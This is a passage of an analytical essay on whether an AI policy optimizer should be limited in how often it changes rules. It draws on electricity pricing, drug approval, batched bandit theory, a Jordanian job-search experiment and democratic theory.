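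The random-walk formula would have predicted far more than 30%. In that formula, the loss from outdated rules is proportional to the time between updates, so switching from yearly to monthly updates should remove eleven twelfths of it. But electricity costs jump during a heatwave or an outage and then come back down, too quickly for a monthly price to follow. Before using the formula to set a review interval, one would therefore have to know whether the best policy drifts away or mostly fluctuates around the same level. If it fluctuates, monthly reviews capture less of the benefit than the formula predicts.

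The form of the limit mattered more than the frequency of updates. Hinchberger and colleagues also studied hourly prices with a ceiling, which works like the upper end of a fixed outer range. A ceiling low enough to bind in a quarter of hours still kept about two thirds of the gain from hourly pricing, and one that bound in 5% of hours kept over 90%. By contrast, the most common kinds of plan, which charge more at peak times or on a few critical days, recovered about 10% each and 17% to 20% together. Critical-day plans recovered about 9% when the utility set a separate price for each of 20 critical days, on the day before, but less than 5% in every market when it set a single price for all of them.

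On this evidence, limiting how far a price may go can sacrifice much less welfare than limiting how often it may change. But limiting the range does less to help people keep up with changes, and the evidence may not apply to employment rules, because appliances can't respond to them automatically as they can to prices.

All these percentages are also shares of a small total. In Holland and Mansur's simulation, moving every customer to hourly prices raised welfare by only 0.24% of the energy bill. A cap that gives up 90% of a gain that small loses little, whereas losing 5% of a gain in life expectancy could be serious.

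### Slow and hasty drug approval

The best-studied case in which delay can lead to deaths is the FDA's approval of new drugs. Critics have accused the agency of being too slow and of being too fast. Its *accelerated approval* pathway lets patients have a drug based on an interim measure of its effect, before a trial has shown that they live longer, and the company has to run that trial afterwards. This resembles letting a policy take effect before its full review.

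*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (2025), a study led by Huseyin Naci of the London School of Economics, estimated what American patients over 65 gained from this head start. It covered about 179,000 people on Medicare, the public insurance programme for their age group, and 90 new uses of cancer drugs that first received accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020. These patients gained about 76,000 years of life in total, according to ecancer's *Accelerated cancer drug approvals deliver limited survival gains at high cost* (2025). They would have lost those years under a cap that held the drugs back until their trials were complete. ICER's *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (2026), a white paper from an American institute that assesses the value of medicines, cites a larger estimate of 263,000 years of life for 911,000 patients by 2022. The estimates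 are fairly close per person, at about five months in the first and three and a half months in the second.

The drugs differed widely in how much they extended survival. Only 45% of the Medicare patients received a drug that turned out to extend survival at all, and three drugs, for melanoma and lung cancer, accounted for more than two thirds of the gain. Delaying most of the drugs would therefore have taken few or no years of life from patients. The large losses would have come from delaying those three, which nobody could have identified with certainty at the time of approval. If the improvements that a policy optimizer finds are as uneven, the average loss from waiting will be a poor guide to the loss from delaying any particular change, and most of the total loss will come from a few proposals that a cap happened to delay.

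Early access also cost Medicare over $20 billion more than the alternative treatments, or about $263,000 per year of life gained. That cost per year ranged from $26,000 for the melanoma drugs to $4.5 million for some breast cancer drugs. A full estimate of the pathway's value would subtract the benefits of spending that money elsewhere. The later review was also often very late. ICER reports that half of the accelerated approvals from 1992 to 2021 became full approvals, after a median of 3.2 years. This means *L* in the second calculation is long, so a useless drug can stay on the market for years.

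Vioxx shows how bad a hasty approval can be. Merck introduced this arthritis drug in 1999 and withdrew it in 2004, after it was found to cause heart attacks. David Graham, a safety expert at the FDA, and his colleagues estimated in 2005 that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 serious heart attacks in the United States, 44% of them fatal, which would be roughly 39,000 to 62,000 deaths. Another FDA official, Sandra Kweder, objected that these figures came from a model with many assumptions and were not real deaths. If each victim lost 16 years of life, as economists have assumed, even the lower figure would mean about 627,000 lost years. This is eight times what the Medicare patients gained from early access to all 90 cancer treatments, though the ratio is only rough because the populations and periods differ.

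Whether faster drug review shows a net benefit can depend on one disputed number. In 2008 the economist Tomas Philipson and three colleagues evaluated a 1992 law under which drug companies pay fees and the FDA commits to deadlines. They concluded that faster reviews had produced a net benefit of $14 billion to $31 billion. But they counted only 1,349 deaths from Vioxx because they relied on a database of voluntary reports, which misses most side effects. Using even the lower of Graham's figures instead turns the net benefit into a loss.

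A slower review might not have saved those people. The deaths measure the harm that a bad approval can do (*hL* in the second calculation), but a longer review prevents only the share *q* that it would have caught. It is unclear whether the FDA would have rejected Vioxx after a longer review. If it had still approved the drug, the extra months of review would only have delayed the harm, and would have delayed good drugs too.

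Philipson now claims a much larger benefit from speed. Fox Business' *The overlooked reason why new drugs take so long* describes a report he co-wrote for Unleash Prosperity, a free-market policy group, that values shortening the process by one year at more than $10 trillion. This is an advocate's figure and includes drugs that companies would develop only because approval became faster. Saving the year would also mean shortening the trials that show whether a drug works. *p* would then probably fall along with *D*, and more of the drugs that reached patients sooner would not help them.

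### Can benefits arrive faster than people adapt?

A defender of caps could reply that much of the loss from waiting is imaginary, because people can't benefit from a policy faster than they adjust to it. There is good evidence that adjustment takes time. *The Long-Run Dynamics of Electricity Demand* (Deryugina, MacKay and Reif, 2020) studied more than 250 Illinois communities that had large, lasting changes in electricity prices. In the first six months, a 10% lower price was associated with about 0.9% more consumption. Two years later, the effect had grown to 2.7%.

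People may also ignore fast changes. In 2015, Spain made hourly electricity prices the default for households. *Estimating the Elasticity to Real-Time Pricing* compared households on these prices with households that were not, and found no difference in behaviour. Perhaps the households on hourly prices had too little to gain by responding, or found the prices too much trouble to follow. This weakens the electricity estimates above, which assume that a 10% price rise reduces consumption by 2%. If nobody responds to the price, a wrong price wastes no electricity and updating it every hour has no benefit.

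But slow adaptation does not reduce the total loss from a delay. Suppose a lasting reform takes two years to reach its full effect. If it starts a year late, it reaches its full effect a year late, because people start adapting to a policy when they encounter it, not when a computer first proposes it. Over the long run they lose one year of the full benefit, as they would if they had adapted overnight, although the loss comes later.

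The reply is much stronger when rules change in rapid succession. If the benefit of each new rule builds up evenly over two years, and every change makes people start again from nothing, then changing the rule every six months yields at most a quarter of the full benefit, and an eighth on average. Changing it every four years yields three quarters on average. The rules that change every six months would have to be six times as good to make up the difference. This is an extreme case, since people often keep what they learned. A family that insulated its house after one price rise still has the insulation when the next one comes, so a series of changes in the same direction wastes less than a series that goes back and forth.

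How binding the limit is also depends on the policy. A higher benefit payment helps as soon as it reaches someone's bank account. A car charger can follow hourly prices without its owner thinking about them, and Hinchberger and colleagues expect the gains from hourly pricing to come mainly from such automated devices. A training rule is different because people plan months of their lives around it.

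For rules like that, *K* in the third calculation should include the effort of adjusting. If 2 million jobseekers each need ten minutes to understand a change to the employment rule, and their time is worth £12 an hour, each change adds £4 million to the £1 million cost of the review. The best interval then rises from 10 weeks to about 22.

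## What is learned by waiting, and how many reviews does a learning system need?

The calculations so far assume that reviewers set the rule exactly right whenever they meet. In practice, the employment service has to learn what works by giving people different kinds of support and seeing what happens, and a frequency cap limits how often it can act on the results. In the simplest model of the problem, though, a system that may change its policy only four times does nearly as well as one that may change it after every person.

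### The two-option problem

Learning theorists call this model the *two-armed bandit*, after a slot machine with two levers. Suppose the service can offer each jobseeker either an adviser or a training course, and doesn't know which helps more on average. A million jobseekers arrive one at a time. Their results vary for many reasons, so the service needs results from many people to tell which option is better. Some people get the worse option while it experiments, but if it stops too soon, it may choose the worse option for everyone who comes later. *Regret* is the total benefit lost by not using the better option from the start.

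Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2016), in *Batched Bandit Problems*, worked out how much regret a decision maker must accept if she can examine the results only a few times. They had clinical trials in mind, where doctors treat a group of patients, or *batch*, under one fixed policy, then study the results and design the next round. Half the people in each batch get each option until a statistical test, run after each batch, finds a clear winner. Everyone gets that option from then on. If there is no winner before the last batch, everyone in it gets the option with the better average so far, because anything learned from the last batch would come too late to use.

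With *M* batches and *T* people, worst-case regret grows roughly as

*T*^(1/(2 − 2^(1 − *M*)))

The worst case is a medium-sized difference between the options, because a large one shows up quickly and a tiny one does little harm even if the service never detects it. The table gives the figures for a million people, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Batches | Reviews | Worst-case regret | People treated before each review |
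|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 2 | 2,700 | 2,700; 139,000 |
| 4 | 3 | 1,600 | 1,600; 63,000; 398,000 |
| 5 | 4 | 1,250 | 1,250; 44,000; 263,000; 640,000 |
| Unlimited | After every person | 1,000 | – |

One unit of regret is roughly the typical spread of individual results. If people's life satisfaction typically varies by two points, a regret of 1,250 means a total loss of 2,500 points across a million people. The figures leave out constants, so they are better for comparing timetables than for predicting a loss. Adding a second review reduces regret by about 7,300 units, whereas going from four reviews to unlimited changes reduces it by only 250. Perchet and colleagues also proved that no method could do much better with the same number of batches.

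### Why the first reviews come early

To derive the formula, let *a* be the most regret the service will accept in any one batch. At first the service knows nothing about the options, and the difference between them could be as large as one unit per person, so the first batch can't be much longer than *a* people. If there is no clear winner after *t* people, the difference is probably smaller than about 1/√*t*, because a larger one would probably have shown by then. The next batch can then run until about *a*√*t* people have arrived without adding more than about *a* in regret.

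The batches therefore end after *a* people, then *a*^(3/2), then *a*^(7/4), and so on. The last one ends after *a*^(2 − 2^(1 − *M*)) people, and setting this equal to *T* gives the formula. With five batches, *a* is 1,250, and the second review comes after 1,250 × √1,250, or about 44,000 people. The later batches can safely be longer only because the earlier ones have ruled out large differences.

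Evenly spaced reviews break this rule. Five equal batches would have 200,000 people each, and if one option were better by a full unit, 100,000 people would get the worse one before the first review. The service would need 800 equal batches to bring the first one down to 1,250 people. Yet clinical trials usually use equal batches, according to Perchet and colleagues.

In their simulations with normally distributed results and between 10,000 and 40,000 people, five well-placed batches did better than a standard learning algorithm that used roughly fifty. Using fewer batches matters most when each result takes a long time to arrive. One real trial tested people for sexually transmitted infections six months after treatment. A trial of that kind would take a year and a half with well-placed batches, while the standard algorithm could need 56 batches and 28 years.

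Adding options doesn't change these results much. Gao, Han and colleagues (2019) showed in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* that regret grows with the square root of the number of options, so it is about 40% higher with four kinds of support than with two. The number of reviews hardly has to grow even with a billion people, for whom five batches would lose about 44,000 units, compared with 32,000 with unlimited changes. Gao and colleagues also proved that choosing the review dates as results come in is essentially no better than fixing them in advance. A legislature could therefore write the dates into law without losing much, if the other assumptions hold.

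### A world that changes

Those assumptions are strong. The effects of each option must stay the same, results must be in before the next batch begins, and one person's result must not depend on what other people get.

The employment service would not have results in time for the first of the four reviews. If 100,000 people register each year, that review would come after less than five days. If it takes six months to see who has found work, 50,000 people will have registered before the first results arrive. Splitting them evenly between the old and new support could produce up to 25,000 units of regret, twenty times the figure in the table. A small pilot doesn't avoid this, because everyone outside it keeps getting the old support, which may be the worse one. Slow results already limit learning here, so a cap that allows a change every few months would add little to the loss.

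Jobseekers also affect one another. A retail course may get its first hundred graduates hired but do much less for the next ten thousand, who all apply to the same shops. Some graduates may take jobs that would otherwise have gone to people with an adviser, which makes the course look better than it is. People may also change their behaviour to suit the rule.

The most important assumption behind a cap is that the world stays the same. Esfandiari, Karbasi and colleagues (2020), in *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits*, studied the opposite extreme, in which the benefit of each option may change arbitrarily from one person to the next. They proved that with *T* people and *B* batches, regret relative to the best single option in hindsight is at least of the order of *T*/*B*. This is because the effects can reverse just after a review, leaving people with the wrong option until the next review.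 With a million people and five batches, the loss is of the order of 200,000. Matching a system with unlimited changes takes at least about 700 batches.

If the review dates are fixed in advance, even 700 batches are far too few. The best achievable regret is of the order of √(*T*(*K* + *T*/*B*)), where *K* is the number of options and *B* is the number of batches. With two options and 700 batches, this is about 38,000, compared with 1,400 when changes are unlimited.

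No labour market is as hostile as that, but none is perfectly stable either. Under the five-batch timetable, the employment service would hold its third review after 2.6 years and its fourth after 6.4. A recession could begin in that gap of almost four years, and nobody would check whether the chosen support still worked until the fourth review. The service can learn a fixed fact in a few reviews, but if the best policy changes over time, it has to keep reviewing at an interval that depends on how fast the best policy changes, as in the best-interval formula above.

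### A job-search experiment in Jordan

Caria, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *An Adaptive Targeted Field Experiment*, tested a learning algorithm on a problem much like the employment service's. In 2019 they and the International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, enrolled 3,770 jobseekers in three Jordanian cities. Of these, 1,663 were Syrian refugees and the rest were Jordanians. The algorithm gave each person one of four kinds of support:

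- 65 dinars in cash, about $92
- information about job interviews and workers' rights
- a "nudge", consisting of a planning calendar and text-message reminders
- nothing beyond the small payment and leaflet that everyone received

The algorithm divided people into sixteen groups by nationality, sex, schooling and work experience. For the first six weeks, everyone had an equal chance of getting each option. After that, the algorithm used earlier participants' answers to a phone interviewer, who asked them six weeks after they enrolled whether they had a paid job. It still assigned one person in five at random, so no option's chance could fall below 5%. For everyone else, the chance of getting an option equalled the current probability that it was the best one for that person's group.

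Adapting the assignments raised employment at six weeks by only an estimated 0.2 percentage points, compared with keeping an equal chance of each option for everyone. The algorithm had little to learn because no option had a clear effect on six-week employment, which was 4.9% among people without extra support.

The later surveys gave very different results. After two months, cash had raised employment among the Syrians by 5.2 percentage points, from 9.1%. After four months the gain was 3.8 points, from 5.2%, and their earnings were 65% higher. None of the options raised employment or earnings among the Jordanians. When Caria and colleagues simulated the same algorithm with two-month employment as its target, 13.4% of people found work, compared with 12.4% under equal random assignment and 11.2% with no support, so adapting nearly doubled the gain over no support.

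Caria and colleagues attribute the difference to the interviewers, not to six weeks being too soon. A stranger made the short six-week call, while the officers who had enrolled the participants carried out the later surveys. Refugees probably trusted these officers more and were readier to tell them about informal work. If so, the algorithm was optimizing for a poor measure, and more policy changes would not have fixed that.

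Comparing the results at two and four months gives better evidence of how the effects changed over time, because the same officers asked the questions both times. At two months, information had raised Syrian employment by 4.7 points, almost as much as cash, and the nudge had raised it by 3.5. By four months, the gain from information had shrunk to 1.9 points and that from the nudge to 0.3, and neither was statistically significant. A system that judged the options after two months would have had little reason to prefer cash to information, although the effect of cash seems to have lasted better.

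The trial also suggested that tailoring support to each group helps. Caria and colleagues estimated that giving each group its best option would raise six-week employment by 1.7 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for giving everyone the best single option. They assumed that each group has exactly one best option. *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments* (Whitehouse, Brunskill and Syrgkanis, 2026) drops that assumption and gets mostly more conservative estimates, but confirms that tailoring helped the Syrians. Neither analysis compared frequent updates with rare ones, so the trial can't show how much a cap on updates would have lowered employment.

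### Learning that only time brings

A bigger experiment can't always replace a longer one. If the service puts ten times as many people on a course, it will find out sooner whether the course gets them hired, but it will still have to wait five years to find out whether they are in work five years later.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both kinds of learning together. People learn *by doing* when wider use of a technology reveals its effects, and *by waiting* when effects emerge over time at the same level of use. Learning by doing risks spreading something dangerous, while learning by waiting delays the benefits. Some effects take both to discover, such as a side effect that appears only among many users and only after several years. The model is about a firm scaling up a risky technology such as AI, so applying it to AI-run policy is an extension.

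In the model, the technology is either good or bad, and nobody knows which. The further the firm scales it up, the more society gains if it is good or loses if it is bad, and the firm can never scale it back down. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator and is more willing to take risks than society, either because it doesn't bear all the harm or because it would capture an outsized share of the gains. The regulator can use any combination of taxes and limits. She doesn't know how the firm learns or how willing it is to take risks, so she looks for the rule that does best in the worst case.

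Koh and Sanguanmoo show that an *adaptive speed limit* is such a rule. At each date, the regulator sets the maximum scale of the technology at the level she would choose herself, given what she knows. The firm can choose any scale up to the maximum at no charge. The maximum rises if reassuring evidence arrives and stays where it is if the evidence is worrying. It never falls, because the firm couldn't comply with a lower maximum.

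The first theorem states that no rule gives a better worst-case guarantee than the speed limit. The firm may know nothing the regulator doesn't, and in that case no rule can do better than her running the technology herself, so no rule can guarantee more than that. The speed limit guarantees this much. If the firm always goes up to the limit, it follows the path she would have chosen. If it stops short, it must have a reason, such as private evidence of danger or a wish to keep the scale low in case bad news arrives later. Because the firm is more willing than society to take risks, a reason strong enough to hold it back would be strong enough for society too.

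The second theorem is about whether the regulator would keep to her own rule. Other rules can give the same guarantee, such as one that sets the same maximum and pays the firm a bonus for reaching it. But once the firm had started, she would want to cancel the bonus, because it encourages the firm to carry on even when it has private evidence that it should stop. Charging the firm for reaching the maximum would weaken the guarantee, since the charge might deter it from scaling up a technology that is probably good. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove, for a finite number of possible scales, that among the rules with the best guarantee, a plain limit with no bonus or charge is the only one she would never have reason to replace. This is a practical advantage because a firm that expected her to abandon the rule could try to influence its replacement.

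They extend the result to the case where waiting also gives time to make a bad technology safe, for example through new laws or safety research. They leave open where the limit should be, who should decide it and how to enforce it. They consider the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training powerful AI systems premature in hindsight, and they do not advocate slowness in general.

Applying the first theorem to a policy optimizer requires assuming that the optimizer is more willing to take risks than the public. That could easily be true of a system that is scored on average life satisfaction, with no penalty when a few people suffer badly. If the system were more cautious than the public, the guarantee would no longer hold, because the system's reasons for caution might not be good reasons for anyone else. The reviewers would also have to work out how fast they would change policy themselves,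 which is hard when they are using an AI system because they don't know the best policy.

### Start now or wait?

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, also recommend a slow start. In their model of an economy with several sectors, society learns about a new technology's risks over time, and it is best to adopt the technology gradually, starting slowly and then speeding up. They add in the published version that if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress calls for slower adoption. They also find that regulating every sector in the same way helps but is generally not enough. By extension, a single cap for every area of policy would probably be too loose in some and too tight in others.

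Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, argues that this advice depends on how people learn. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the harms over time whether or not anyone uses the technology, which Gans calls "lab learning". If harms appear only through use, people learn nothing about them by waiting.

An example based on his model shows the difference. Suppose a new employment rule brings a benefit of 1 a year if it is sound and a net loss of 2 a year if it has a hidden flaw, and the chance of a flaw is 25%. The rule can run for at most two years. If it starts now, the expected benefit in the first year is 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.25. If the service discovers any flaw by the end of that year and can undo the rule, the expected benefit in the second year is 0.75, because the service keeps the rule only if it is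 sound. If it can't undo the rule, the expected benefit in the second year is 0.25 again.

| How a flaw comes to light | Can the service undo the rule? | Start now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| With time, even if nobody uses the rule | No | 0.50 | **0.75** |
| With time, even if nobody uses the rule | Yes | **1.00** | 0.75 |
| Only through use | No | **0.50** | 0.25 |
| Only through use | Yes | **1.00** | 0.25 |

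Waiting is better only in the first row, where the service can't undo the rule but can learn about it without using it. The 0.25 advantage is the *option value of waiting*, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. It exists even though the rule looks beneficial on average from the start.

Gans also allows partial adoption. In the third row, the service would do best to start with about three quarters of jobseekers, for a total of 0.53. It would still have a good chance of finding the flaw, and fewer people would be stuck with it. Someone who expects the rule to do more harm than good, but is not too pessimistic, may also want to start small to find out whether it does.

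Most changes to an employment rule seem to belong in the fourth row. The service can change the subsidy threshold back from 14 weeks to 26, and it probably can't learn the effects of the 14-week rule without using it. Gans points out that laboratory tests tend to miss how people react to a new technology and to each other, which is most of what matters here. On this reasoning, the service should usually try a promising change at once and watch the results closely.

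Reversibility also removes an important part of Koh and Sanguanmoo's argument. They assume every increase in scale is permanent, so the only way to keep the option of a small scale is to stay small. If the service can go back, it doesn't need a speed limit to keep that option. But repealing a rule doesn't undo its effects, as with the jobseeker who lost her flat, and if the harm from a bad course takes three years to appear, jobseekers will have been taking it for three years. The case for a speed limit is therefore strongest where harm appears late and lasts. In those cases, limiting the number of people under the new rule would help more than limiting how often the rule changes.

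### Chasing noise

A system that changes policy very often may also be reacting to chance. Suppose the service receives 2,000 new jobseekers a week and randomly assigns half of them to a new rule that raises life satisfaction by 0.05 points. If individual scores have a standard deviation of two points, the difference between the two groups' weekly averages has a standard error of 0.09, nearly twice the size of the real effect. The worse rule will look better in about 29% of weeks. With a quarter's data, the chance of picking the wrong rule falls to about 2%.

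This is an argument against relying on too little data. A system that keeps all its results can avoid that even if it changes policy every week, because it can base each decision on everything it has learned so far. But if the world is changing, old results become misleading, and the system has to choose between including them and using only recent results, which are noisier. San Francisco's parking formula, for example, uses only recent occupancy figures, which are noisy.

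Repeated testing can also lead the service to adopt changes that do nothing. Suppose it tries 52 changes in a year, none of which has any effect, and adopts each one that passes a test with a 5% rate of false alarms. On average it will adopt two or three of them, and the chance that it adopts at least one is 93%. A cap of four trials a year would reduce that chance to 19%, but so would a stricter test, which would still let the service adopt a large improvement at once. Perchet and colleagues use a stricter test of this kind, which requires a margin wide enough to allow for repeated looks at the data.

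The algorithm in Jordan may have responded to noise for a while. It favoured the nudge when it began to adapt, then slowly reversed course after the twentieth week. The nudge had no significant effect on six-week employment in the final results, so its early lead was probably luck. The early lead did little damage, partly because the algorithm was slow to move away from equal shares.

Frequent changes also make it hard to tell which change caused what. If results take six months and the rule changes every week, 26 versions will come into force before the first one can be judged. If each new version applies to people who have already registered, a single jobseeker may be subject to all of them, and nobody can say which one helped her. The service could instead keep each person on the version she started with. But to detect an improvement of 0.05 points four times out of five, it would need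 about 25,000 people under each of the two rules being compared. Recruiting them at 2,000 newcomers a week would take 25 weeks, on top of the wait for results. An effect ten times as large would need only 250 people under each rule, or less than two days' intake.

Even after the results are in, data from a system that constantly adapts can mislead reviewers. Whitehouse and colleagues explain that such a system gives apparently inferior options to fewer and fewer people, which can bias the usual estimates. If an option does badly at first by chance, few more people get it and its average stays too low, whereas an option that does well at first by chance goes to many more people, which moves its average back towards the true value. Reviewers who simply compare the averages will then tend to underrate the options the system has dropped. Caria and colleagues guarded against this by never letting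 an option's chance of being assigned fall below 5%. As a result, one participant in five was still getting support at random in the last week of the trial, regardless of what the algorithm had learned.

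## Why have democratic theorists defended slowness, and do their arguments support a cap?

Democratic theorists have defended slow lawmaking for reasons beyond the time it takes to learn what works. They make at least five arguments, which are easy to confuse because they all favour slowness. The arguments rest on different premises, so a cap that satisfies one may fail to address another. The theorists were not writing about policy optimizers, so each application to the employment service below extends their arguments.

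### Time for people to change their minds

The oldest argument is that slowness guards against error. In *Federalist, no. 63* (1788), a newspaper essay urging Americans to ratify their new constitution, James Madison argued for a Senate partly to protect people from themselves. He warned that passion, the lure of dishonest gain or the lies of interested parties can lead a public to call for measures it will soon regret. A Senate could delay these measures and give people time to reconsider. His example was Athens, which sentenced citizens to drink hemlock one day and voted them statues the next.

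The argument assumes that such mistakes fade with time and that somebody has the power to stop the measure in the meantime. An AI system doesn't act in anger, but it can act on false information from interested parties. Suppose a company that runs training courses for the employment service coaches its trainees to give high scores in the life-satisfaction survey. The courses will seem to work, and the system will send more people on them. If each new rule has to wait a month, an auditor with the power to stop it may discover the coaching in time. So the argument supports human review before a change takes effect, but it gives no reason to delay changes that reviewers have already approved.

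Delay can also prolong an error. Madison noticed that large countries are less prone to sudden passions but can stay under the influence of a falsehood for longer. Similarly, if the coached scores have already shaped the rule, a frequency cap keeps that rule in force until the next permitted change. Madison's historical evidence for senates was thin. He named Sparta, Rome and Carthage as the only long-lived republics and pointed out that all three had a senate.

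The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron makes a modern case for care in lawmaking. In *Principles of Legislation* (2006), he compares lawmaking to marriage in the Book of Common Prayer, as something nobody should enter into lightly, and warns that hasty laws can do injustice. He thinks care involves more than taking time. In *Representative Lawmaking* (2009), he argues that a society should make its laws openly, in an institution that everyone knows is there to make them. Judges make law too, but they present it as applying existing law, so the public can't properly hold them to account as lawmakers. Waldron also defends large assemblies, despite their noise.

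The employment service would be doing the same if it passed off its weekly revisions as applications of one vague rule. Waldron's objection would hold even if the revisions came once a decade. Publishing each revision as a change of rule, and saying who is responsible for it, would partly meet the objection without slowing the revisions down.

His complaint about speed concerns New Zealand, where he grew up. Its Parliament has a single chamber, and a simple majority can put a bill under "urgency", which removes the waiting periods between stages and can also remove the public committee hearings. In a 2008 lecture, *Parliamentary Recklessness*, he questioned whether the remaining safeguards were enough. Scoop's *International Expert Warns New Zealand's Law-Making Process Is In Grave Danger* (2008) quotes him as saying that New Zealanders excused the loss of each safeguard by pointing to another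 country that lacked it, and never considered how many they had lost in total. An employment service could make the same mistake and end up with almost no safeguards if it stopped giving advance notice because road tolls change without any, then stopped seeking approval for each change because San Francisco's parking director doesn't need it.

### Do hurried laws turn out worse?

If deliberation corrects errors, hurried laws should need more repairs. Some evidence suggests they do, but it is weak. McLeay, Geiringer and Higbee (2012), in *‘Urgent’ Legislation in the New Zealand House of Representatives*, studied every urgent bill from 1987 to 2010. Parliament used urgency at some stage for 830 bills, and 88 times it skipped the select committee, the stage at which anyone may comment. In interviews and parliamentary debates, participants named laws they thought were flawed because of the rush,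 and some said Parliament had often amended urgent laws later. But McLeay and colleagues concluded that they couldn't tell whether urgency usually makes laws worse without much more research.

The Corruption Research Center Budapest (2015) measured how many days Hungarian bills took to go from submission to publication as law, and how many corrections the laws needed soon afterwards. Its preliminary results suggest that the faster lawmaking since 2010 has had some negative effects on legal stability, the preparation of laws and public consultation.

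Even a strong correlation between haste and later amendments would be hard to interpret. A government with a secure majority can pass bills quickly and also amend them easily, so the majority may explain both. Parliaments also hurry in emergencies, when the facts soon change and laws may need amending anyway. And for a policy optimizer, a quick amendment may show that the system is working, because the optimizer is supposed to correct its rules as results come in. A better test would compare the harm that hurried and unhurried rules did before anyone corrected them.

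Court rulings might be a clearer sign of bad law than amendments, but New Zealand can't provide that evidence because its courts have no power to strike down an Act of Parliament.

### Law that people can plan by

*Federalist 62* (1788), by either Madison or Alexander Hamilton, warns against changing laws so often that someone who knows the law today can't guess what it will be tomorrow. It argues that law can't serve as a rule of action when it is "little known, and less fixed."

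The legal philosopher Lon Fuller later described, in *The Morality of Law* (1964), eight ways a ruler can fail to make law at all. One is to change the rules so often that people can't guide their actions by them. Fuller thought that sudden changes resemble retroactive laws, because both can ruin the plans of people who relied on the old rule. Even so, he doubted that a constitution could sensibly limit how often laws may change.

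The argument applies when people plan around a rule and can't foresee how it will change before they finish carrying out their plans. Suppose a woman has been out of work for 20 weeks, and the service subsidises employers who hire people after 26 weeks of unemployment. A baker promises her a job in six weeks, when he can claim the subsidy. If the service then raises the threshold to 40 weeks, he may withdraw the offer.

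There are at least two ways to protect her without slowing the rule down. One is to let everyone keep the threshold that was in force when they registered. The service could then change the threshold every week for newcomers without affecting her plans or the baker's. But each year would add 52 thresholds, all in use at once, and a baker with three applicants might need to check three of them. *Federalist 62* also complains of laws too voluminous to read, and this solution would bring that problem back. A certificate stating each applicant's threshold would help.

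The other way is to publish a formula. For example, the threshold could be 26 weeks when unemployment is 4% and fall by two weeks for every half-point rise, so at 5% it would be 22 weeks. The threshold would be updated monthly and might change each time, but anyone who followed the unemployment figures could see the changes coming. The law would then be predictable without having to change slowly.

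A learning system can't offer that much predictability. If the service could write down in advance how the rule would respond to every result, it would hardly need the system. The service could still apply the current formula every month and let the system propose a new one once a year.

If the service wants the system to change the threshold directly, a step cap helps. With a limit of two weeks a month, the woman can work out the worst case. The threshold could rise to 28, 30 and then 32 weeks while she waits, and she would reach it after twelve weeks instead of six. The baker may accept that risk, but he could not plan around a threshold that might rise to any level. Of the five arguments, this one most strongly supports limiting the size of changes, but only when nobody can predict them and the people affected can't keep their old terms.

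### Time to organise against a change

Before people can oppose a change, they have to learn about it, work out what it does and find allies. *Federalist 62* observes that frequent changes favour the few who have the money and skill to watch them and trace their consequences. Under a weekly rule, a large recruitment agency could assign someone to follow the threshold and time its hiring accordingly, but a baker with two employees probably couldn't.

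New Zealand's usual procedure gives opponents of a bill a lot of time. Select committees normally have six months to study a bill, and they advertise for comments and hold public hearings. Urgency can remove all of this, as well as the usual three-day wait between a bill's introduction and its first debate, according to RNZ (2024). One Parliament passed 13 bills entirely under urgency in its first 100 days, more than any of the previous five Parliaments did in theirs, according to the New Zealand Law Society's *The rule of law and good legislation*. McGregor's *Can parliamentary urgency and public accountability peacefully coexist* (2025) reported that a "people's select committee" wanted to hear from people urgency had shut out. An unofficial committee like this can collect objections but can't amend the law.

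Notice before a change takes effect gives opponents enough time to fight that one change, but it doesn't help much against a steady stream of them. Suppose an association of jobseekers has enough staff to examine one rule change every three weeks, or about 17 a year. If the service makes 52 a year, the association will miss 35 of them. Extending the notice period from one month to six won't reduce that number, because the backlog will still grow by 35 changes a year.

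This is a strong reason for a frequency cap, since fewer changes leave more time to examine each one. The cap would have to limit the content of each revision as well as the number, or the service could combine a quarter's changes into one package and the association would be no better off. An alternative is to let the association suspend any change it objects to until reviewers have examined it. The association could then skim all 52 changes and concentrate on the few that matter most, although it might overlook a harmful change that looked minor.

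A right to reverse changes after they take effect gives opponents less protection, because by the time they have organised, employers may have hired people under the new rule, and those who benefit from it will defend it. An automatic review within a fixed time might still be enough for rules that are easy to undo, such as the subsidy threshold. One proposal in New Zealand would have required a select committee to carry out such a review of every law passed under urgency, but Parliament's Standing Orders committee rejected it, according to interest.co.nz.

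### Results that voters can see

Madison also argued, admitting that it would sound paradoxical, that frequent elections can make a government less accountable. Voters can judge measures that have an immediate effect, but other measures work only as part of a long series, and an assembly that sits for one year can contribute only one or two of them. Holding that assembly responsible for the final result would be as unfair as blaming a tenant with a one-year lease for not finishing improvements that take six years. Voters also can't tell how much each assembly contributed to the result.

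A policy optimizer makes this worse because it acts more often than any assembly. If the service revises its rule every week and average life satisfaction falls over four years, voters will not know which of the 208 revisions to blame. Spacing the changes out would make the causes easier to see. But Madison's remedy was a body that lasts long enough to answer for the whole series of measures, and it did not include passing fewer of them. By analogy, voters could judge the minister who chose the system's goal and limits on what happened over the whole term. This would be much easier if the service kept some randomly chosen districts on the old rule for comparison.

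Judging the whole series also has a drawback. A voter who likes the new rule on advisers but hates the one on subsidies can only accept or reject them together. But she has the same problem with any government, and nobody expects to vote on each regulation separately.

A frequency cap also doesn't reduce the share of changes made too close to an election for voters to see their effects. Suppose results take six months to appear and elections come every four years. Voters can't yet see the effects of the last 26 of 208 weekly revisions, or the last two of 16 quarterly ones, which is one in eight either way. To let voters see early results from every change, the service would have to stop making changes six months before each election, and any improvements it found in that time would have to wait.

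### Politics out of step with the economy

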